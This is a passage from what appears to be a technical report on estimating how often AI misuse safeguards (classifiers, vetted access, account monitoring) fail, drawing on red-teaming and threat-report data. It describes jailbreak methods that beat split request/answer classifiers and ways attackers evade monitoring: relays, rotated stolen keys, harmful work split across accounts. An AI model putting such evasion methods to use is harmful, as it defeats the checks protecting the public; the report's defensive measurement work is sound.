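| 1% or more | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

The system card for Fable 5.1 reports a test in which the security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against the model with 100 harmful queries and 100 dual-use ones, which could serve attackers or defenders. The attacker got useful information for none of the harmful queries and two of the dual-use ones. If the queries were independent, the true success rate is probably below 3% for harmful queries and between 0.2% and 7% for dual-use ones. Both figures describe the model and its classifiers together.

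Anthropic also reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" the company's own test of how many harmful examples they flag. If the examples were independent, a perfect score on 300 would support an upper bound of 1% on the share the classifiers miss, and a perfect score on 30,000 would support a bound of 0.01%.

They often aren't. A developer may write 30 harmful requests and produce ten paraphrases of each, and a classifier that recognises one paraphrase will probably recognise the others. Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

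n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of items in each family and ρ measures how closely the results within a family agree, from 0 to 1. If ρ is 0.5, the 300 requests count as about 55 independent ones, and a test with no misses supports a bound of 5.3%. If ρ is 1, they count as 30 and the bound is 9.5%. A test with no misses gives no information about ρ, so the analyst has to assume a value or count each family as one item.

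### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on classifiers. Its Constitutional Classifiers are language models that it trains on examples another model writes from a "constitution", a list of rules about what is and is not permitted.

The first version dates from January 2025. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got it to answer ten harmful questions. After more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody had got it to answer all ten with even half the detail of an unprotected model. But the prototype refused far too many ordinary requests. Anthropic then built a second set of classifiers, which raised refusals on its traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, and tested those with automated attacks. The red-teaming result and the small increase in refusals therefore come from different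 classifiers, and it would be misleading to quote them as if they described one.

In further attacks on this generation of classifiers, red-teamers did find universal jailbreaks. Some scattered a harmful request among harmless material, and others had the model disguise its answer so that it looked innocent on its own. Both exploited the fact that one classifier checked the request and another checked only the answer. These attacks also tended to make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test fell from 74% to 49% under one such attack and to 32% under another.

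Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems:

- The last-generation system has separate classifiers for requests and answers.
- The exchange classifier reads the answer together with the request that led to it.
- The two-stage cascade runs a cheap exchange classifier on everything and passes about 10% of traffic to a more accurate one.
- The production-grade system replaces the cheap classifier with a probe. It passes on about 5.5% of traffic and combines the scores of the probe and the second classifier.

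Red-teamers tried to get answers to eight questions about weapons. A vulnerability counted as high-risk if a single attack got answers to more than five of them, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The intervals below are exact 95% limits for the counts and assume, generously, that the attempts were independent.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Per 1,000 queries | Interval per 1,000 | Production traffic refused |
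|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.001 to 0.032 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 | 0.036% |
| Production grade | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 | 0.050% |

Four attacks got the last-generation system to answer all eight questions, and took an average of 27 hours each to find. One attack did the same to the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production-grade system without finding a universal jailbreak. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours. The production-grade system needs about a fortieth of the exchange classifier's computing power.

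Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade. Expert red-teamers outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools, according to a footnote. The bounty results therefore depend on who took part as well as how strong the classifiers were.

The production-grade system has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on one vulnerability, which is very little evidence for a ranking. If its true rate were the same as the last generation's, a result at least this favourable would occur about 15% of the time. For the two later systems, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants test questions and marking schemes, and raised the maximum reward to $35,000. Some of these changes probably made the attackers more effective, so the comparison may understate how well the newer systems performed.

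### Why the vulnerability rate is not a failure probability

One vulnerability in 198,000 queries is a rate of about 0.000005. If an analyst used that rate as the probability of failure on demand in the LOPA formula, the classifier would score better than the highest safety integrity level for plant equipment.

The published rate divides the number of complete attacks by the number of individual queries people sent while developing them. Someone may send thousands of variations on one idea before it works or they give up. If the same people had sent twice as many hopeless queries, the rate would have halved with no change in the classifier. The rate also depends on whose queries are counted, and Anthropic left out users with a classifier refusal rate of 5% or less because they might not have been red-teaming.

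The success rate is much higher when measured per campaign rather than per query. The successful attack took 30 hours, so 1,736 hours amounts to roughly 58 campaigns of that length. One success in 58 is 1.7%, with an interval from 0.04% to 9.2%, and is over 3,000 times the rate per query. This estimate is still crude because participants differ in skill and learn as they go, but a campaign is at least something an actor might attempt.

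Even a per-campaign figure would describe only the people who chose to join a bounty programme. For the two-stage cascade, if the 569,000 queries were independent, finding no universal jailbreak would put the rate below about one in 190,000 by the rule for zero misses. The outside experts' queries came from a different population, so that bound did not apply to them.

Red-teaming hours are more useful for the time-based method of Clymer and colleagues than for estimating a failure probability. To estimate that probability, the developer could give independent teams the same budget and aim as the actor in the scenario and count each team as one trial. By the table above, 29 teams would all have to fail before there was good evidence that the classifier had a risk reduction factor of 10.

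### A probe and a classifier trained on the same data

The probe in the production-grade system feeds into the second classifier's decision, so the two count as one layer. A harmful exchange that the probe does not pass on never reaches that classifier, and the chance of a miss is:

P(miss) = P(not passed on) + P(passed on) × P(missed, given passed on)

The second classifier cannot reduce the first term at all.

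Cunningham and colleagues found some evidence that a probe and an external classifier respond to different things. They scored jailbreak attempts with a probe and two external classifiers, all trained on data from the same source, and compared how each pair ranked the attempts. The two external classifiers' rankings were more alike than those of the probe and the better external classifier. Averaging the scores of the probe and the better classifier also stopped more attacks than using either alone or combining the two external classifiers.

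So safeguards with the same training data can behave differently, and one that reads a model's internal activity may add protection that another text classifier does not. The paper describes this as more independent errors, but a ranking covers all the attempts, including the many that both safeguards catch easily. Suppose two classifiers each miss the same five attempts out of 100. If they rank the other 95 in unrelated orders, the rank correlation is only about 0.14 (0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings), even though the second classifier stops nothing that the first missed.

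The test also used a fixed collection of past attacks, so nobody was trying to defeat the probe and the classifier together. The result supports combining the two into one better safeguard, but it does not justify multiplying their miss rates as if they failed independently.

### One domain and one version

Like FAR.AI's cost estimates, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) shows that the difficulty of jailbreaking a model varies by domain. On one model, the institute's experts needed about five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse and ten minutes to find one for other harmful requests. *State of Jailbreaks* attributes the gap to companies' investment in protecting a small set of topics. A miss rate measured on biology is therefore no basis for crediting a classifier in a fraud or malware scenario.

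Safeguards also differ widely between model versions. The institute's experts broke one model's safeguards against biological misuse in ten minutes with a publicly known method. Breaking those of a model released six months later took more than seven hours and a new attack. These times cover all the safeguards on each model, and each describes a single attack, so they are better evidence of how much protection varies than of what any one classifier stops. The institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested.

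More recent figures show similar jumps in how often models themselves refuse. On one set of cyber jailbreak tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5%.

A new version can also change which requests count as harmful. Claude Fable 5.1 lets any customer search source code for vulnerabilities, which Fable 5's classifiers often blocked. An old test set that labels such requests as harmful would count each one the classifier allows as a miss, even though the new rules permit it.

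A classifier may miss more misuse after the developer upgrades the model it protects, even if the classifier itself hasn't changed. The AI Security Institute warns that an attacker could talk to a more capable model in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model does not understand. A miss rate therefore applies only to a specific pairing of classifier and model.

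## Measure what access controls and account monitoring stop

Access controls and account monitoring are harder to measure than classifiers. They act on people and organisations, so each trial is a whole attempt to get an account or finish a campaign. Developers have published few such trials. An analyst can still break each safeguard into steps, identify which steps have evidence, and work out how much the steps without evidence matter.

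### Who gets access

Four kinds of access control are common.

| Control | Whom it stops | What defeats it | What a developer could measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | People who cannot or will not attach a real name to an account | A stolen or borrowed account | The cost of obtaining a verified account |
| Vetted access | People who cannot show a professional need | A false affiliation or an approved insider | The share of unsuitable applicants who get approval |
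| Regional block | Customers in excluded countries who do not hide where they are | Resellers and relays in other countries | The cost of a way round, and how quickly a banned user returns |
| Staged release | Everyone outside a short list, for a limited time | Someone who works for a listed organisation or its suppliers | How many people can reach the model, and how many outsiders have done so |

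Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* distinguishes two parts of OpenAI's checks on individuals who want fewer refusals for cybersecurity work. The first connects the account to a real person through a government ID, know-your-customer checks and signals such as device health. The second is a physical security key that protects the account at each login. The key guards against a thief taking over a verified account, which the ID check does not, but it does not stop a verified owner who intends harm.

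Identity checks can also approve people by mistake. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected accounts and asked their owners to apply again. Its explanation does not give the number of affected accounts. Dividing that number by all approvals in the same period would have given an upper limit on the share of approvals wrongly granted because of this fault.

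### Two vetted-access programmes

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Any customer can use Fable, which has safeguards that block or limit risky work in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is for customers Anthropic has vetted. An attacker's options with each therefore depend on its safeguards, and the access check determines which safeguards apply to the attacker.

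Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers for security work:

- Defense Access covers tasks such as malware analysis. Individuals can apply with photo ID, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- Red Team Access covers authorised attacks and the development of exploits. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users each.
- Specialized Access covers tests of systems such as power grids, for up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government.

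Applicants for Red Team Access must supply evidence that Anthropic can check, such as an accreditation or a public credit for finding a software flaw. They also attest to their security controls, including background checks on staff. An attestation is weaker evidence than an inspection, so an analyst should not credit a background check that nobody outside the organisation has confirmed.

Some of the rules limit the damage from theft. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company's September threat report, describes criminals who ran attacks for about three weeks using one stolen API key, the code that identifies a customer's software. Defense Access requires customers to replace such keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will not accept long-lived keys. The seven-day rule would have limited the criminals to at most a week, unless they could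 also steal the replacement key.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme illustrates how much a user's access to cyber capabilities can depend on approval. Daybreak Blue, for defensive work, reduces refusals on some of OpenAI's general models. Daybreak Red, which only organisations can apply for, adds models trained for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models carried out advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%.

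Suppose a share q of harmful requests comes through Red accounts. The share of harmful requests that the models complete is then:

q × 0.95 + (1 − q) × 0.015

If q is 1%, the models complete 2.4% of harmful requests, and Red accounts produce 39% of those completions. If q is above about 1.6%, Red accounts produce most of them. OpenAI's test did not measure how often an attacker could get around the refusals. Under attack, the completion rate for ordinary users would probably be higher, and q would then have to be larger for Red accounts to produce most completions. No developer appears to have published an estimate of q.

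The formula adds two routes to harm. An actor who fails the access check can still attack the public model, while one who passes it meets fewer refusals. No actor has to get past both the access check and the public model's classifier, so multiplying the failure probability of the first by the miss rate of the second would be a mistake.

Both companies also let approved firms use restricted models on a client's behalf. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes an arrangement in which the client never gets access to the model. Nobody can then reach the model through the client's account, but someone at the approved firm still has to establish that the client owns the system it wants attacked.

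### Regional blocks and staged release

Anthropic does not offer its models in some countries, but its threat report describes many cases of people there using them anyway. One platform served dozens of life-science researchers, some with ties to military institutions, by sending their requests through servers in the United States. Anthropic banned the platform's accounts in May 2026. The operator returned within days and, within weeks, was using new subscriptions under new identities. Another account was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers.

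Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. That count includes only efforts that got past the controls and that Anthropic then noticed. It leaves out anyone who gave up when blocked, so it can't be used to estimate the probability that the block fails. A cautious analyst would give a regional block no credit against a state-linked laboratory that can pay a reseller for access.

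Staged release restricts a model to a short list of organisations while the developer works on safeguards. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Expanding Project Glasswing*, which extends the list, acknowledges that Anthropic had yet to develop safeguards strong enough for a general release. Fortune (2026) reported, citing Bloomberg, that a group of outsiders had been using Mythos Preview since its release. One of them worked for a contractor to Anthropic, and the group used leaked information about the company's earlier practices to guess where the model was. The group had reportedly not used it for cyberattacks.

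The number of organisations on an access list can therefore understate how many people could reach the model. In another case, a Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways of reaching an unreleased Claude model and attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. According to Anthropic, every attempt to reach the model failed. One success and one failure are too few to estimate how often such attempts succeed, but a developer could begin to estimate this by logging every known attempt.

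### Test the access check directly

A developer could hire a team to apply for access under invented affiliations and count the approvals. If all 29 of 29 independent applications were rejected, that would be good evidence that the false-approval rate is below 10%, but only for applicants about as skilled and well funded as the team. Staff could also recheck a random sample of past approvals in more depth.

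Planted applications don't test whether access controls stop approved insiders, whose applications are genuine, or people who use stolen accounts. To assess protection against theft, a developer could record what stolen or resold accounts sell for and how long they keep working, then compare the total cost with the budget of the actor in the scenario. If a working account costs $500 and the actor has $30,000, the check adds little delay. Clymer and colleagues' ban evaluation measures a similar quantity, the time needed to replace a banned account.

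### Monitoring as a chain

Account monitoring stops a campaign only if four things happen in order. A system detects the campaign, a person or program reviews the flag, the reviewer makes the right decision, and somebody acts on it before the harm is done. The chance of success is:

P(stopped) = P(detected) × P(reviewed | detected) × P(right decision | reviewed) × P(action in time | right decision)

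The vertical bar means "given", so each term covers only the campaigns that got through the previous step.

Suppose monitoring detects 90% of campaigns, staff review 80% of those flags in time, and in 95% of the reviewed cases they make the right decision and cut off access before the harm is done. The chance of stopping a campaign is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 0.68. The chance of failure is about 0.32, which is a risk reduction factor of about 3. Perfect detection would reduce the chance of failure only to 0.24. A factor of 10 would require each of the three rates to be about 96.5%.

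If nobody reviews its flags, a detection system stops no misuse, however good the detection is. It therefore earns no credit on its own, just as a tank alarm earns none without an operator to respond to it.

Raising the detection rate can also lower the share of flags that staff are able to review. Suppose the system in the example raises 1,000 flags a week, including false alarms, and staff can review 800. The developer lowers the threshold so that the system detects 0.95 of campaigns, but it now raises 2,000 flags. Staff can still review only 800, or 0.4 of them, and the chance of stopping a campaign falls from 0.68 to 0.36. Reviewing the most serious flags first would reduce the loss if the system ranks them well. A detection rate therefore means little without the number of flags and the number of reviewers.

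### How long the harm takes

The threat report gives the length of several operations. The table below assumes, generously, that monitoring flags each one as it starts.

| Operation | Length | Time left after a one-day response | Time left after a seven-day response |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems | About 3 hours | None | None |
| Theft of login tokens for more than 40 corporate networks | About 34 hours | 10 hours | None |
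| Attacks on about 30 AI companies | About 4 days | 3 days | None |
| Attacks run on one stolen API key | About 3 weeks | 20 days | 2 weeks |

A team that always responds within a day could have cut the three-week campaign short but would have been no use against the three-hour one. The same monitoring can therefore count as protection against a slow biological weapons project but not against a quick intrusion. Even in the longer campaigns, some victims would have lost their data before the team responded.

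A ban can also come after the model has already helped build a harmful system. A consultant used Claude to build a platform for Mali's state intelligence service that was designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic detected this and banned the account, but the ban did not affect the platform, which runs on local computers with a local model. If the scenario defines harm as a working surveillance system, this case counts as a failure of the safeguards, even though monitoring detected the misuse and led to a ban.

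### Harmful work in small pieces

Monitoring can catch misuse that a classifier cannot detect in any single request. The threat report describes a procurement manager in Moscow who used Claude to evade trade controls by obtaining European goods through intermediaries. The requests for quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers each looked ordinary. In another case, a studio ran more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps. No single conversation revealed that the studio was deceiving its customers and charging them for it.

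Looking at an account's requests together can reveal an attacker whom no single request would expose. Suppose an attacker is 1.3 times as likely as an ordinary customer to send each request in a campaign. A classifier that judges each request alone would have little reason to block any of them. But if 20 such requests are independent pieces of evidence, an attacker is 1.3²⁰, or about 190, times as likely as an ordinary customer to send the whole set. If the attacker spreads the requests evenly over ten accounts and the developer cannot link them, the figure for each account is only 1.3², or about 1.7.

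Even a ratio of 190 may not justify an automatic ban. If one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, only about 2% of the accounts with that record would belong to attackers. Somebody therefore has to look at the rest of the evidence in the review step.

Attackers make accounts hard to link. A French-speaking hacktivist rotated between stolen API keys so that the traffic mixed with the keys' owners' traffic. Relays create the opposite problem, since many people share one account and an unusual pattern may come from any of them. Developers should include both arrangements when they test monitoring, or the detection rate will apply only to attackers who use one account of their own.

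### When the customer reviews the flags

A monitoring system cannot link requests unless somebody stores them. Many businesses had zero data retention, under which the developer discards prompts and answers after processing them. In June 2026, Anthropic ended this for its most capable models and began keeping data for 30 days. Regulated firms objected, and in September Anthropic announced an alternative in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. A public beta of the alternative opened on 23 November.

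Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer keeps the data in its own cloud storage under its own encryption keys. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, reports that Anthropic's software makes occasional 15-minute scans of this data for signs of sophisticated attacks. When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates an alert file that Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which is unrelated to the structured argument of the same name. The file contains no prompts or answers, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026).

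In *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, Abdullahi adds that the file identifies the flagged transcripts and the type of harm. The customer's security team reviews them and reports back to Anthropic, which also receives an alert but cannot read the data. Abdullahi suggests assigning a team that can respond within seven calendar days.

So Anthropic runs the first step of the chain and the customer runs the rest. A bank with a security team on duty all night and a small firm that checks its alerts on Mondays would have the same detection rate but very different failure probabilities, so an analyst cannot give the system one failure probability for all customers. A seven-day response would also be too late for three of the four operations in the table.

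The arrangement probably works best against stolen credentials. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that requests made with a stolen key look ordinary one at a time, but the customer knows what its own staff normally do and has a strong reason to stop a thief. If the customer itself is the attacker, the people reviewing the alert may have caused it, and the analyst should give their review no credit. Misuse by an employee falls between these cases, and the credit depends on whether the reviewers are independent of that employee.

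Anthropic has not disclosed how long a period the scans cover, so an outsider cannot tell how far apart an attacker would have to space the steps of a campaign to avoid notice. Abdullahi lists types of data that the system does not cover, including uploaded files and batch job results. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that the customer's staff cannot directly read the stored safety records, which are in a protected format. Reviewers may therefore depend on the firm's own logs, and an analyst should check that those logs exist.

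### What threat reports can show

Anthropic's September report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, which it describes as the most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones. They are good evidence that particular ways around the safeguards have worked. For example, a researcher in an unsupported country spent weeks planning bird flu experiments with two of Anthropic's weakest models because classifiers blocked that work on stronger ones. The regional block failed, but the classifiers limited the help the researcher could get.

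The cases cannot show how often the safeguards work. A detection rate is the number of campaigns detected divided by the total number of campaigns, and nobody knows the total because the developer's records don't mark the campaigns that monitoring misses as misuse.

Larger counts have the same limitation. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. Anthropic separately studied 832 accounts it had banned over a year for malicious cyber activity, choosing those with enough detail to assess thoroughly. A rise in either number could mean more misuse, better detection or stricter rules.

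The September report also found no misuse of Fable or Mythos models apart from one case of illicit distillation, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. This is consistent with the stronger safeguards and access checks on those models working. But Fable was available for only part of the period, few customers had Mythos, and monitoring could have missed some misuse.

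Comparing two sources of detection can give a rough estimate of how many campaigns go undetected. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* says the company learns of suspicious activity from its own tools and staff, as well as from intelligence partners and public sources. If its tools found 60 campaigns in a year and outsiders reported 20, 15 of which the tools had already found, then the tools caught 75% of the campaigns outsiders reported. If they caught the same share of all campaigns, the total would be about 60/0.75 = 80. The two sources together found 65, so about 15 went undetected.

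Ecologists use this method, capture–recapture, to count animals. It assumes that the two sources find campaigns independently. If both are more likely to find campaigns by clumsy attackers, the true total is higher than 80 and the detection rate is lower than 75%, so 75% is best read as an upper limit.

### A cautious value without published figures

Developers have published almost none of the numbers needed for these calculations. The descriptions of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards include no detection rate and no record of how quickly customers respond. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives a false-approval rate for its access programme.

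A developer can fill the gap with planted campaigns. A red team carries out realistic misuse through ordinary accounts, approved accounts and accounts that simulate stolen access, without the reviewers knowing, and stops before causing real harm. The developer records when each campaign was flagged, reviewed and cut off, and counts it as a safeguard failure if the team would have finished before the cutoff. Each campaign is one trial of the whole chain, so the developer doesn't have to multiply separate estimates for each step.

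Suppose the safeguard fails in ten of 30 planted campaigns. The observed failure probability is 0.33, with an exact 95% interval from about 0.17 to 0.53. A cautious analyst would use 0.53, which gives a risk reduction factor of a little under 2. If customers review the flags, the test has to include their teams, and a result from a large bank should not be applied to a small firm.

Without such a test, the defensible failure probability for monitoring is 1, which gives it no credit. The same value applies, whatever the test found, to any harm that an attacker can complete in less than the maximum response time the developer guarantees. For vetted access, a cautious estimate would start from the upper limit on false approvals and add an allowance for stolen accounts and insiders. If the developer has no data on theft or insiders, the analyst can calculate the value of q above which the whole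 estimate would exceed the tolerable risk, and ask the developer to show that q is smaller.

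## Find what the safeguards share

Multiplying the failure probabilities of a classifier and account monitoring is correct only if the campaigns that get past the classifier are no harder for monitoring to stop than other campaigns. Before calculating or testing anything, the analyst can look for reasons to doubt this by listing what each safeguard depends on and marking any dependency that two or more of them share.

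### Draw a dependence map

A dependence map is a table with a column for each safeguard and a row for each kind of thing safeguards rely on. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists six things that AI systems for writing, defending and testing software may share, including training data, the model they are derived from and the tools around them. For safeguards against misuse, nine rows cover most cases: training data, written policy, base model, label source, vendor, hosting, credentials, staff and triggering signal. The label source is the person or model that decided which training examples were harmful. Credentials are the logins that can change or disable a safeguard.

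1. List every safeguard that could stop the scenario, along with anything that can disable it, such as a list of exempt customers.
2. Fill in the nine rows, tracing each entry back as far as possible. "Another company" is not enough, because that company may have built its classifier on the same open model as the developer.
3. Mark every entry that appears in more than one column, and any entry that is itself the output of another safeguard. If a vendor will not disclose an entry, treat it as shared.
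4. Compare the map with the running system. After the petrol overfill described earlier, HSE told operators to check their equipment physically and compare it with their drawings and risk assessments. For software, this means reading the live configuration as well as the design documents.
5. For each mark, describe one event that would defeat both safeguards.

The map below is for an invented company that hosts a chat model called M. Shared entries are in bold.

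| | Refusal training | Classifier | Account monitoring | Identity check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | **Red-team prompts** | **Red-team prompts** | Records of past bans | Vendor's ID scans |
| Written policy | **Weapons policy** | **Weapons policy** | **Weapons policy** | Access rules |
| Base model | **M** | **Small copy of M** | **M, which summarises cases** | Vendor's image model |
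| Label source | **M as grader** | **M as grader** | Review team | Vendor's staff |
| Vendor | **Developer** | **Developer** | **Developer** | Outside company |
| Hosting | **Cluster A** | **Cluster A** | Cluster B | Vendor's servers |
| Credentials | **Safeguards admin** | **Safeguards admin** | **Safeguards admin** | Accounts admin |
| Staff | Training team | Classifier team | **Review team** | **Review team, for appeals** |
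| Triggering signal | **Conversation text** | **Conversation text** | **Classifier's flags** | New account |

Refusal training and the classifier share eight of the nine entries. The identity check shares only one, but the number of shared entries does not measure dependence. If one reviewer wrongly grants an appeal against a failed identity check and later dismisses an alert about the same customer, both safeguards have failed because of that one entry.

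### One policy, several safeguards

Safeguards that follow the same written policy share its gaps. If the weapons policy omits a precursor chemical, the model learns to discuss it, the classifier learns to allow it, and the reviewers close any alert about it. A test set written from the policy would omit the chemical too, so the gap would show only when someone from outside asked about the chemical. Developers can reduce this risk by asking subject experts to write test requests from the scenario without seeing the policy.

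Even a complete policy doesn't make separately built safeguards independent. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the equivalent assumption for ordinary software, that programs written separately from one specification fail independently. Engineers had proposed running several such programs and taking the majority's answer, and the expected gain in reliability depended on this assumption.

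Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million inputs. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that this would have happened on about 126 inputs.

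In the preliminary analysis, every fault shared by several programs appeared at both universities, so using a second university did not prevent shared faults. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from California failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, they would be expected to share less than one failure.

Knight and Leveson doubted that the specification had caused the shared mistakes, because an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities. The programmers had misunderstood the same points of geometry and computer arithmetic. One possible explanation for this overlap is that compilers and tests remove unusual mistakes first and leave the common ones. Similarly, after a developer has patched everything its red team found, the remaining weaknesses may be ones that the safeguards and the red team have in common.

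The same mistake did not always make programs fail together. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which caused between 71 and 206 failures in each, but only eight inputs made more than one of the four fail. Another shared mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in a second, and the first program failed every time the second did. Safeguards with very different miss rates may therefore still share a weakness. Safeguards that share a weakness may also rarely fail together, so a mark on the map is a reason to measure how often they do.

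*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. Five coding agents, which are systems that use a language model to write and test software, received the original specification. Between them, the agents used 23 models and wrote in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those programs never failed on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

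Most faulty programs calculated the circle that passes through three points, when the task needed the smallest circle that contains them. Ron and colleagues attribute many of the joint failures to parts of the specification that are hard or ambiguous, and the circle seems to have been hard. Other conditions exposed an ambiguity about how to measure angles.

Combining the programs still helped. Ron and colleagues formed every group of three and took a majority vote, which reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131, about a factor of three. If programs with the same individual failure rates had failed independently, the average would have been about 0.3, a reduction by a factor of more than 1,000.

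Ghanem explains the general mechanism using a model from Eckhardt and Lee's work on software reliability. Some inputs are hard for every system, so separately developed systems fail on them more often than on others. Suppose 10% of harmful requests are hard, and each of two classifiers misses half of the hard ones and none of the rest. Each classifier then misses 5% of harmful requests. Even if the classifiers share nothing and their errors on hard requests are unrelated, 2.5% of harmful requests get past both. Multiplying their miss rates would give 0.25%.

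### What a second vendor adds

A shared base model can more directly cause two safeguards to fail together. Two classifiers built from one model may fail to understand the same rare language or code, and an attack developed against one is more likely to work on the other. Ghanem cites research in which inputs designed to fool one model also fooled others, to the extent that the models had similar structures. The obvious remedy is to get the second safeguard from another company, and several studies indicate roughly how much this helps.

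Ron and colleagues compared pairs of programs from the same coding agent with pairs from different agents, using only pairs in which both programs failed at least once. Of the 158 pairs from different agents, 87 (55%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 34 of 52 (65%) from the same agent. Failures showed no positive correlation in 32% of the pairs from different agents and 12% of those from the same agent. Using a different agent therefore helped only in some cases. The comparison is only a rough guide to the effect of using different vendors, since two of the five agents ran models from Google.

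Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined many more models, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On the larger leaderboard, with 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random guesses. On the smaller one, with 71 models, it was 60%, compared with 33%.

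Whether two models came from the same company made only a modest difference. On the smaller leaderboard, when two models of average accuracy both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time if they came from different companies and 62% if they came from the same one. For models from different companies that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure rose to about 74%. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a company added about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture added about 8.

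Models from different companies can also be very similar. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two. An analyst who saw only the vendor row of a map would have recorded these models as separate.

These percentages do not directly measure how often two models fail together, because Kim and colleagues start from questions that both models got wrong. Two models might each get ten questions in 100 wrong, have only one of those in common and give the same wrong answer to it. They would agree on 100% of their shared errors but fail together on only one question in 100. A classifier that either blocks or allows a request can miss a harmful one only by allowing it, so joint failure depends on whether two classifiers miss the same requests.

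*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) comes closer to that question. Its measure starts with how often two models agree and subtracts how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree. The result is scaled so that 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means they agree completely. For yes-or-no decisions without probabilities, the measure tests whether two models are wrong on the same items more often than independent models would be.

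Researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes on both benchmarks. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and question difficulty explained little of it. A developer that buys its second classifier from another leading company may therefore get less diversity than from a weaker model, although the weaker model would miss more on its own.

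None of these studies tested safeguards, and none involved an attacker. They support using a second vendor, but they don't justify multiplying two miss rates just because the vendors are different. Ghanem reports similar results from Nogueira and colleagues' study of 12 models and 224 programming problems. Combining five programs by majority vote achieved less than half the gain that independent failures would have allowed, and the choice of models mattered far more than the programming language or the prompts.

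A different kind of safeguard may add more protection than another vendor's language model. A cap on the number of requests per account does not interpret text, so clever wording cannot defeat it. Ghanem makes a similar argument for fixed rules and formal checks in software, but acknowledges that they cover only the faults they were designed to catch. A request cap could slow a long biological project, but it would not stop someone from getting malware in a single answer.

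Two methods applied to the same model can also overlap more than they appear to. Goel and colleagues cite unlearning, which aims to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Researchers proposed it as a complement to refusal training, but later work found that the two work similarly.

### Training data and labels

Safeguards trained on the same examples have the same gaps in their training. If the red team wrote all its prompts in English, refusal training and the classifier may both work poorly in Swahili. Someone who plants misleading examples in a shared dataset could also weaken every safeguard trained on it. These problems would show up as groups of related requests that both safeguards miss, often of a type that became common after the developer collected the data.

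A developer could train each safeguard on examples from a different red team, though each would then have less training data. The benefit is uncertain, because Cunningham and colleagues' probe and external classifier behaved differently even though they shared a data source.

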